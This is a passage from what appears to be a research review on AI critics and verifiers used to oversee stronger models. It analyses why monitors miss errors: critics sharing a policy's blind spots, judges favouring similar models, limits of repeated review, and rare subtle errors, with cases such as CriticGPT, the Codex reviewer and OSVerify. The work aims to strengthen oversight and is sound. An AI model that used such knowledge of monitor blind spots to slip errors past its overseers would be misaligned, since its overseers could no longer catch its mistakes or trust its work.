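If old errors are the problem, a developer can try to produce new ones throughout training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does this by training two Llama models with 8 billion parameters against each other. One model, the generator, rewrites a correct step from a reference solution to make it wrong. The other, the process reward model, judges whether the rewritten step is correct. The generator gains a point if a wrong step passes as correct, gets nothing if the reward model catches it, and loses a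 point if the step is still correct. The reward model gains a point for a right verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict.

Once the reward model reliably catches one kind of error, the generator gets no reward for producing it and has to produce another kind. Half of the reward model's training examples are unaltered steps. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still catch the errors it used to catch.

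The team proves that a version of this game has a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. They don't claim that training reaches it. Even if it did, the reward model would be well prepared only for this generator's errors, and a stronger policy may make different ones. The generator changes one step of a correct solution, while a strong policy may overlook something at the start and reason consistently from there.

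A program labels the rewritten steps by comparing their wording, names and numbers, and order of operations with those in the reference solution. This takes no human labour, but the labels can be wrong. The program may mark a valid step as an error because it takes a different approach from the reference. It may also miss an error that stays close to the reference, and the reward model would then lose a point for catching that error. Subtle errors are probably the most likely to be mislabelled.

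Juneja and colleagues measured the benefit by letting the reward model guide stronger policies step by step as they solved problems. With gpt-oss-120B as the policy, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems was 89.4% with the team's reward model and 84.3% with one of the same size that had learned from an automatic search through possible solutions. On the 500 competition-style problems that Zhang and colleagues also used, the two reward models were almost equal (91.4% and 91.6%). On a third set, both did worse than letting the policy judge its own work (70.7% and 67.4%, against 80.0%). An 8-billion-parameter generator can therefore produce errors that make a reward model more useful to a much larger policy, at least on some problems. The experiment doesn't show whether the reward model found the larger policy's errors, because the team scored only the final answers.

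In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) change the critic's reward rather than the errors it trains on. They first tried basing the reward only on the policy's revision, as Xie and colleagues had done. Depending on the exact reward, the critic became either too cautious, so the policy kept its wrong answers, or too aggressive, so the policy changed right answers to wrong ones. In both cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

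The solution trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic is rewarded only for correct verdicts. In the second, it is also rewarded when the revised answer is right, while the training keeps its verdicts from getting worse. On competition-style problems, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained this way judged 85.2% of a same-sized model's answers correctly, compared with 71.4% for a critic trained with the earlier method. A second round of both stages raised a smaller critic's accuracy from 82.8% to 86.5%. The model being reviewed stayed fixed throughout, so the second round gave the critic more practice on the same model's answers rather than preparing it for a better model.

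The team also paired the 7-billion-parameter critic with a 72-billion-parameter policy model. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3% on competition-style problems and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA, a set of harder questions from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The paper doesn't make clear whether the critic had trained on the smaller model's answers or the larger one's, so the result is limited evidence about whether training on a weaker model's mistakes helps a critic find a stronger model's.

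The critic correctly judged 89.2% of answers to the competition-style problems and 46.6% of those on TheoremQA. Since 78.6% of the policy's TheoremQA answers were wrong, the critic caught between 32% of the wrong answers (if it raised no false alarms) and 59% (if it rejected every right answer). Critics trained with older methods did worse. Their verdicts were right about as often as the policy's answers were, which is the accuracy a critic would get by approving every answer.

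Another of the team's tests shows that improved answers can be weak evidence of a good critic. With a small reasoning model as the policy, a critic trained only to imitate example critiques raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 21.6% to 29.8%. But its verdicts were right only 24.4% of the time, so it was approving most of the wrong answers. The new critic's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, but it raised accuracy only slightly more, to 30.4%. Most of the improvement probably came from giving the policy a second attempt.

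Xi and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the reference solutions and had it examine 600 critiques, of which it rated 93.3% as high quality. This comes closer to testing whether a critique identifies the actual error. But the team selected only critiques that had led to a corrected answer, so the figure doesn't account for errors the critic missed.

### Where the correct labels come from

Most of these methods take their labels from something that exists before the critic starts work. Xie and colleagues and Venkatkrishna and colleagues ran tests on the programs, Zhang and colleagues and Xi and colleagues compared final answers with known ones, and Juneja and colleagues used reference solutions. Such labels can be right even if nobody notices the error. For example, a faulty program will fail its tests even if no programmer can see what is wrong with it. In principle, these labels can therefore stay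 accurate when a policy's errors become too subtle for people to notice.

Labels based on test results or final answers can show that there is an error but seldom where it is, and they miss errors that leave the result unchanged. They also exist only for problems that someone has already solved or knows how to test. A developer who uses these problems to train critics that locate errors, then uses the critics on open-ended work, is also relying on their skill transferring from one type of task to another.

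Shao and colleagues train a verifier for proofs in ordinary language. Each time they retrain it, they use it to train a better prover, whose proofs then give the verifier harder material. They replace the human labels with many more automatic reviews when those proofs are hard to check.

Extra reviews can catch errors that a single review usually misses. If a verifier finds a certain error in 10% of its reviews, and the reviews are independent, at least one of 20 reviews will find it with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The next verifier can then learn to find such errors in one review. But if each review has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent problem in a sound proof, 20 reviews will report at least one about 64% of the time. The method therefore depends on the meta-verifier, which judges whether reported problems are real.

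More reviews will not produce a correct label for an error that the verifier never finds. If the proof is then labeled sound, the next verifier learns to approve that kind of error. The same can happen if the meta-verifier wrongly dismisses an error that the verifier found. People could still correct such labels if they can confirm the problem once someone points it out.

Shao and colleagues report strong results in competition mathematics, which suggests that the verifier was good enough to train a strong prover. Those results don't show how well the verifier would review a stronger prover trained elsewhere. The method is designed to help the verifier keep up with its own prover, so it mostly avoids the need for a verifier that transfers to stronger models.

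### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The evidence so far shows that training a critic on a weaker model's mistakes can still be useful when it reviews a stronger model. It doesn't show how many of the stronger model's errors the critic misses because its training examples came from a weaker one. To find out, researchers would need to train otherwise identical critics on different models' errors and test them all on the same model.

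Researchers could have a weak, a middling and a strong policy attempt the same problems. Using only problems that each policy sometimes gets wrong would keep difficulty from distorting the comparison, as it did for Zhou and colleagues. Experts would mark the first error in each flawed solution. They would then train three copies of one base model, each on the same number of sound and flawed solutions from a different policy, and leave a fourth untrained.

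All four critics would review the strong policy's solutions to new problems. The errors should be ones that the policy made naturally and that experts have located. The researchers would report the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and how often each critic named the true first error. If the critic trained on the strong policy's errors did much better than the one trained on the weak policy's errors, the difference would show how much accuracy is lost by training on the weak policy's errors. If those two did equally well, and better than the untrained copy, developers could safely train critics on errors that people understand. If all four did badly, they would probably lack the ability to find the errors, and the next step would be to repeat the test with a larger base model or more reasoning.

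Results from the critic trained on the middling policy would show whether the loss grows gradually. This matters because a developer's critic will usually be one generation behind the policy, and a small loss at each generation is much easier to manage than a sudden failure.

Expert labels would be the main expense, since training three critics would take far more labelled solutions than Hard2Verify contains. Using programs would cost less, because tests can label the training programs as correct or incorrect, and experts would only have to locate the bugs in the final test set. The *Aletheia* testbed already has programs by weak and strong models and a measure of how wrong each program is. It would mainly need verifiers trained on the strong models' programs and a test set of strong models' nearly correct programs with the bugs marked.

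## Errors that the critic and the policy share

Even a critic trained on the policy's mistakes can miss an error that it would have made itself. This is most likely when the critic comes from the same model as the policy. A critic from another developer may be only slightly better, if strong models tend to make errors in the same places.

### How two strong models miss the same error

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a common misconception can end up in both the policy and the critic. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

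Similar training methods may also give models similar habits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. About half of the wrong labels on those items were "contradiction", though that label was correct for only 16.5% of the whole set.

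A critic that solves the problem itself can share an error without examining the policy's reasoning, because it will approve a wrong answer that matches its own. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated such a critic by marking other models against one model's answers. Less accurate models scored higher than they should have, especially those from the same developer as the model that supplied the answers, while more accurate models scored too low because they lost marks wherever they were right and that model was wrong.

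Such a critic approves a wrong answer when it fails on the same problem as the policy and gives the same wrong answer. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. At that rate, a critic that fails on 40% of the problems the policy gets wrong will approve 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the policy's wrong answers. If both models get better at solving problems, but the policy's remaining errors are on problems so hard that the critic fails on 80% of them, the critic will approve 48% of the remaining wrong answers.

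When the critic and the policy reach different wrong answers, the critic correctly rejects the policy's answer. But it is comparing that answer with its own faulty solution, so it may well blame the wrong step.

### Whether mistakes become more alike as models improve

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To remove this effect, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

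$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance. If two models are each right on 80% of questions with five options, then by chance both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same one of the four wrong options on a quarter of that 4%, so the expected agreement is 65%. If the models actually agree on 79% of the questions, κ is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.4. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities each model gives to every option, so it also registers near-agreement.

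The team sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both question sets. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easier ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern independently. In their data from 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer added 2.2 points. In a larger set of 349 open models, the accuracy effect was smaller, at about 5 points, and having the same developer added 6.6 points.

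Some of this similarity may not come from real mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error, and this happens more often with accurate models. Many questions also have one tempting wrong option, whereas CAPA assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for tempting options by estimating chance agreement from other models' wrong answers to the same question. The cause of a shared error matters little to an overseer, because the critic misses the error whether both models chose the same tempting option or learned the same false belief.

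Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity affects reviewing. Nine models judged free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions). Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the team controlled for accuracy. The scores combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how much of the favouritism came from missed errors. The models in both 2025 studies are well behind today's.

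### A model reviewing its own work

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models often correct an error in someone else's text but leave the same error alone in their own. Tsui placed a wrong answer or faulty reasoning either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is the percentage by which this rate is lower when the error is in the model's own reply. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28.4% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28.4/80 = 64.5%. The average blind spot for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was also 64.5%.

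These models had enough knowledge to correct the errors, since they did so when the errors seemed to come from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples that included self-correction reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training contains many such examples, had little or no blind spot.

A developer who uses a matched critic can avoid most of this problem by presenting the policy's answer to it as someone else's text. But that may not help much with errors that the model makes naturally. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors. They may have lacked the knowledge to find the rest, or had it and failed to use it. In the paper's example, the user doesn't ask the model to check anything, so a critic told to look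 for errors might find more.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, comparing models that checked their own answers with models that checked answers by others. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the answers. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checks by another model in the same family, and most from checks by a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families.

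This comparison varies the strength of the policy as well as its family, so it is weaker evidence for using a critic from another family than it appears. A strong model that checks itself is reviewing a strong policy, but its score on other families is averaged over strong and weak policies. Weak policies leave more errors to remove, and Zhou and colleagues found those errors easier to catch. Self-review could therefore look worse as models improve even if family made no difference.

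Lu and colleagues also found that critics approved more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This may also partly reflect the models' strength, since two models that usually solve a problem correctly will often write similar solutions. Goel and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they controlled for accuracy.

Lu and colleagues offer another reason why strong models gain little from self-review: they have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Whatever the cause, asking a strong reasoning model to check its answer again is unlikely to help much.

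### What repeated checks can remove

If one review misses an error, another might catch it. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models what happens when a critic reviews the same answer several times and an answer passes only if every review approves it. Each error has its own probability α of slipping through a review. The share of errors left after k reviews is the average of α^k over all the errors:

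$$m_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^k\right]$$

If a critic has a 30% chance of missing each error, three independent reviews leave 0.3³ = 2.7% of the errors. Suppose instead that the critic always misses a fifth of the errors and has a 0.125 chance of missing each of the rest. One review still leaves 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30% of the errors, but three leave 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%.

The table adds a case from Han's paper, in which the average is again 30% but the errors range smoothly from very easy to very hard to catch:

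| Reviews | Every error has the same miss rate | Miss rates vary smoothly | A fifth of errors are never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15.3% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.6% | 20.2% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 1.8% | 20.0% |

Later reviews catch a smaller share of the remaining errors because earlier reviews have already caught the easier ones. In the last column, 30 of every 100 errors remain after the first review, and the critic never catches 20 of those. After the second review, 21 remain, including the same 20. Repeated checking therefore helps only with errors outside the blind spot that the critic and the policy share.

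Adding reviews can even make the accepted answers less accurate if the critic sometimes rejects right answers. In another of Han's examples, half the answers are right, and a single review accepts, on average, 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Among the answers that pass every review, the share that are right rises from 69% after one review to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. It falls because each further review removes some right answers, while the wrong answers that nearly always pass remain.

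A developer can check for this problem by running the critic twice on wrong answers whose errors are already known. If each run misses 30% of the errors and the misses are independent, both runs would miss the same 9%. A much higher figure means the same errors keep getting through. Two runs can't show whether the critic never catches those errors or catches them rarely. Han simulated one critic that always missed a tenth of the errors and another that caught that tenth 3% of the time. Their results looked nearly the same after five reviews of each error and were clearly different only after 50.

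This test has to use the policy's own errors. Suppose a developer instead tests the critic from the last column on planted errors that all happen to fall outside its blind spot. The critic will miss 12.5% of them in one review, so the developer will expect three reviews to leave about 0.2%. But three reviews leave 20% of the policy's real errors, about a hundred times the expected share. Errors collected from a different policy can mislead in the same way.

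Han proves that when miss rates vary across errors, extra reviews are less effective than independence would predict, and that errors the critic never catches set a floor on the share missed. Both results require repeated reviews of the same error to be independent and equally likely to miss it. That is reasonable for several runs of one critic with the same prompt, but less so for a mixed group of critics. Han tested the method only on simulated data, so the share of errors that real critics never catch remains unknown.

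Zhou and colleagues' experiment showed that the average catch rate falls as policies get stronger. Han also takes from it that stronger policies produce more errors that are nearly impossible to catch, but the average could fall if every error became somewhat harder to catch and none became impossible. In that case, more reviews would still help. Tsui inserted the errors and measured a relative loss, so the resulting 64.5% is not an estimate of the share of errors that are never caught. Han's description might suggest that it is, because Han calls it the share of models' own errors that survive self-checking.

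### Whether a different critic breaks the correlation

Han advises changing the critic rather than running it more often. The simplest change is to use a critic from a different developer, but studies from 2026 suggest that this alone makes only a modest difference. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among 15 recent models, where 0 means no relation and 1 means failing on exactly the same questions. On a mixture of standard tests, the average was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

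Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers, and their errors had an average correlation φ of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

For nine judges, the result is about 2.2, and with the same correlation it could not exceed 2.6 however many judges were added. The majority was right on 72% of the items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Changing the prompt, letting the models reason in writing and adjusting the randomness of their answers made little difference. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

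A different name doesn't guarantee a different model either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A developer who wants a second opinion should measure how much two critics' errors overlap.

For three or more critics, comparing them in pairs isn't enough, as Chen proves. Suppose a policy makes four equally common kinds of error, A to D, and each critic misses two of them:

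| | First critic misses | Second critic misses | Third critic misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of critics | A and B | A and C | A and D | 25% of errors |
| Another group | A and B | A and C | B and C | None |

In both groups, every critic misses half of the errors and every pair shares a quarter of them. Only the second group covers everything.

Chen measured shared errors directly with 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 competition-style mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predict. A program graded the answers by matching them with a key, so some of these failures could be mistakes in the key or correct answers written in an unexpected form. On a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7% when they had to write their own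 answers, but on almost none of the multiple-choice versions, where at least one of the 67 models will often be right by luck.

These results are also somewhat encouraging, because at least one model had the right answer on most problems. At least one model was also right on 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5% and a majority vote of 15 models on only 84.3%. A vote fails when most of the models share an error. An overseer who can confirm a located error needs only one critic to find it, so critics from several families may help more than the voting results suggest. However, the overseer also has to check every critic's false alarms.

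Changing the prompt didn't help Kohli's judges, but Naik and colleagues' varied prompts exposed errors in proofs that a single prompt missed. Kohli's judges chose a label for a short pair of sentences, whereas some of the proof prompts gave the critic a different task, such as repairing the argument. This suggests that a new prompt helps most when it changes the critic's task.

A different kind of critic may also help. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), similar language models tended to misclassify the same documents, while RoBERTa, an older type of model that depends more on the labelled examples it learns from, made different mistakes. But RoBERTa sorts documents into categories and can't write a critique. In principle, tools have the clearest advantage, because the result of running a program doesn't depend on either model's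 judgment. A test can still miss an error, though, if the model that wrote it overlooks the same problem as the policy.

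## What changes when errors become rare

As a policy improves, its errors become rarer and subtler. Both changes make a critic's flags less reliable, so they are easy to confuse, but they affect the overseer differently.

### Rarity and subtlety

Suppose a critic reviews 100 outputs and mistakenly flags 10% of the sound ones. Zhou and colleagues measured the catch rates in the table for one critic on a weak and a strong policy; the other figures are invented. Accepted outputs are those the critic doesn't flag.

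| | Flawed outputs | Catch rate | Flags that are right | Errors missed | Flawed share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common errors | 40 | 68% | 82% | 12.8 | 19% |
| Rare errors | 10 | 68% | 43% | 3.2 | 3.8% |
| Rare and subtle errors | 10 | 17% | 16% | 8.3 | 9.3% |

When errors only become rarer, more than half of the critic's flags are wrong, but it still reduces the flawed share from 10% of all outputs to 3.8% of the accepted ones. When errors also become subtler, it reduces that share only to 9.3%, compared with 10% if outputs were flagged at random. Even then, the critic misses fewer errors than when errors were common, 8.3 per hundred outputs instead of 12.8. The overseer may therefore be safer than before even though the critic contributes almost nothing, because the improvement comes from the policy making fewer errors.

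The two effects separate neatly if we write flag precision P as odds. With π for the share of flawed outputs, C for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{C}{F}$$

When errors become rarer, the first factor on the right falls, and when they become subtler, the second falls. In the example, rarity divides the odds that a flag is right by six, and subtlety by another four. A better critic can raise only C/F. If 1% of outputs are flawed, C/F has to be 99 for half of the flags to be right, so a critic that catches 68% of errors would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%.

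The constant false-alarm rate is a simplification, since Zhou and colleagues found that critics also reject fewer right answers when the policy is strong. With fewer false alarms, a critic can have good flag precision despite a very low catch rate. If the false-alarm rate fell to 2% in the last row, 49% of the flags would be right, but the critic would still miss 8.3 of the 10 errors.

### What CriticGPT achieved in 2024

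Rare errors were already a problem when McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT. Many of ChatGPT's answers contained no severe problem, so they were of little use for training a critic. Contractors also agreed less often on which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. Planting bugs in code made errors more common, at least in the training data. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs than critics trained with planted bugs.

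The team tested CriticGPT on new planted bugs and on natural ones. The natural bugs came from programs where a ChatGPT rater had given a low score and clearly explained the problem. These bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, as expected, since somebody had already caught them. The natural set therefore left out the errors that raters overlook. Both sets also contained only code with known bugs, so neither shows what share of the critic's flags would be right if most programs had no bugs.

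Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT reviewed the same kind of code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors, and raters preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, raters preferred its critiques 63% of the time. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some of the programming libraries.

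Training greatly improved CriticGPT's performance on planted bugs. By a rough extrapolation, prompted ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match it. But the training also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were uncommon among the planted bugs.

Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. To control this trade, the team added a search procedure. CriticGPT starts each comment by quoting a passage of code, so the procedure opens a quotation and has CriticGPT continue in four different ways. It keeps the two continuations that the reward model scores highest, opens another quotation after each, and repeats this until there are 28 critiques. It then chooses the critique with the highest value of

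$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

For example, one critique might score 1.0 with two quoted passages and another 0.4 with five. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. With λ = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. By changing λ, a developer can therefore trade off missed bugs against invented ones without retraining the critic. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best policy, because finding out would have required collecting separate training data for each one.

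People can also filter out false alarms. In another experiment, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often keeping or deleting its comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though more than those people wrote alone. They were much more complete than the critiques people wrote alone but no more complete than CriticGPT's, which suggests that people mostly removed bad comments and seldom found what CriticGPT had missed.

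The experiment closest to the case of rare errors used ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave only 6% of supposedly flawless answers such a low rating.

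CriticGPT therefore found problems that raters had overlooked, but about three quarters of its reports didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover all answers rated flawless. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating just because a critique was persuasive. Reviewing the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first turned up more real problems and fewer invented ones, which would help an overseer with little time.

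CriticGPT failed most clearly on errors that were common but subtle. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques by an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. Half of the programs were wrong, so rarity can't explain the failure. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation, because they sampled many solutions to find such difficult pairs but only one critique per solution.

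### A code reviewer in daily use

OpenAI later built a reviewer for Codex, its coding system, which comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a program). It reviews every pull request inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external ones a day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that they chose to catch somewhat fewer errors in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

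They want each comment's expected benefit to exceed its expected cost. Let p be the probability that a comment is right, S the cost it saves if so, V the cost of checking it, and A the further damage if it is wrong. The comment is worth making if

$$pS - V - (1-p)A > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{V+A}{S+A}$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching the bug now would save 20 minutes later, the comment has to be right at least half the time to save time overall. A 2.5% chance of being right is enough if catching the bug would save ten hours. A critic whose flags are right only 16% of the time could be worth having for serious errors but not for small ones. This assumes that people keep reading its comments, and the harm from losing their attention is much harder to estimate. The calculation also leaves out the bugs that the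 critic misses.

GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when the team gave it the whole code repository and let it run code than when it saw only the proposed change. Better information therefore raises C/F in the odds formula, whereas asking a critic to comment less often usually lowers both C and F.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote on its own, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. If each pull request that drew comments had only one, about 17% of Codex's pull requests were changed in response. Errors that developers thought worth fixing were therefore still common in 2025. For pull requests written by people, 53% of comments led to a change. The reviewer could be less reliable on Codex's code, but the tasks may also have differed. A change also doesn't prove that the comment was right, because an author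 may follow a needless suggestion, especially when Codex helps make the change.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer with less computation. It still caught a large share of known serious issues when using a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code. But its catch rate dropped faster on Codex's code than on people's code as the team reduced its reasoning. An earlier reviewer had found all the test issues and people had confirmed them, so the test can't measure how many issues both reviewers miss.

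The team accepts more false alarms from the automatic checks it uses to train Codex, because catching mistakes matters more there and nobody has to read each flag. But if the errors of the model being trained were as rare and subtle as in the last row of the first table, 84% of the outputs that training penalized would be sound.

### Proposing errors and checking them separately

Another way to reduce false alarms is to have one model suggest possible errors and another check each suggestion. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called OSVerify, for cases where an AI system produces many attempted proofs, only a few are valid, and experts have little time to review them. They therefore limit the false-alarm rate and try to catch as many flawed proofs as possible within that limit. The same approach suits cases where errors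 are rare, because most flags are then false alarms.

OSVerify works as follows:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts, and then usually splits each of those in two again.
2. A proposer looks for errors in the whole solution and in every part, with the full solution still in view.
3. A validator judges each proposed error 16 times, and each time decides whether it is unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
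4. The system rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts for any single proposed error reaches a set threshold.

The validator has to be very reliable, because the system rejects a sound solution if the validator wrongly confirms even one error. If ten errors are proposed in a sound solution and the validator has a 1% chance of wrongly confirming each, the system will reject the solution about 10% of the time. Nie and colleagues therefore also trained the validator with reinforcement learning, using examples of serious and harmless errors.

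The table shows catch rates with the false-alarm rate limited to 5%. The Putnam is a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and First Proof is a set of research problems. All the methods used gpt-oss-120B, a fairly weak model chosen to represent a critic reviewing work beyond its own ability.

| Test set | 16 votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
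|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Voting 64 times instead of 16 hardly changed the results on the Putnam and First Proof problems, so the gain doesn't come simply from more computation. On Hard2Verify, training the validator didn't help, because the proposer had not suggested a serious error in most of the flawed solutions that remained.

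The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic because the team chose each threshold using the test solutions. In a stricter test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify with an untrained validator caught 45 of 58 flawed solutions (78%) and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid ones (4%). Voting with a threshold set the same way caught none of the flawed solutions.

More than half of the solutions in every test set were flawed, so these tests don't show how OSVerify performs when errors are rare. If it caught flaws and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the stricter test, 68% of its flags would be correct with 10% of solutions flawed, but only 16% with 1% flawed. These estimates are very uncertain because two false alarms in 50 valid solutions are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. With 1% of solutions flawed, the share of correct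 flags could be anywhere from about 5% to 60%. The valid Putnam solutions were official ones, while AI models wrote the flawed ones, so OSVerify might raise more false alarms on valid proofs by AI models.

The team also used OSVerify with stronger models on current research. It found mathematical mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after the corrections. Whether errors are rare therefore depends on whether "errors" includes every mistake or only those that overturn a main result.

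*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory proof in which OSVerify found an error that 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed. Some of those rounds used a newer model than OSVerify did, so OSVerify's method probably made a difference. However, Liu helped develop OSVerify and worked on the proof. Selected successes like this one also don't show what share of errors OSVerify catches or how often it raises false alarms.

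### Why rare errors are hard to count

OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Liu reports that within days, three were withdrawn because of a sign error and 14 were revised. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but that figure includes only problems somebody had already found. To learn the real error rate, experts would have to check manuscripts nobody had reason to doubt.

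As errors become rare, experts have to check more outputs to find each one. At an error rate of 1%, they would have to check 5,000 outputs to find about 50 errors. If the outputs were olympiad proofs that took as long to label as those in Hard2Verify, checking them would take at least 12,500 hours. Even then, 50 errors give only a rough estimate of a critic's catch rate. If the true rate is 68%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%. To reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60% between two generations of policy, researchers would need about 350 errors from each generation, which means checking 35,000 outputs per generation.

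Measuring flag precision, the share of flags that are correct, takes much less work than measuring the catch rate. Suppose 50 of 5,000 outputs contain errors, and the critic has a catch rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It raises 529 flags, of which 34 are correct. Experts can find this out by checking only the flagged outputs, but to learn that the critic missed 16 errors, they would have to check the other 4,471. Developers can therefore easily notice when a larger share of the critic's flags are wrong, but may not notice when it starts to miss more errors.

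Experts also miss errors, and an ordinary answer key then lists the flawed outputs as valid. When Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 solutions labeled valid in Hard2Verify, they found that five were flawed. One relied on a theorem that doesn't exist and reached a probability of 1/2, although the official answer is about 1/3. A perfect critic would have flagged all five, giving it a false-alarm rate of 12% under the original key.

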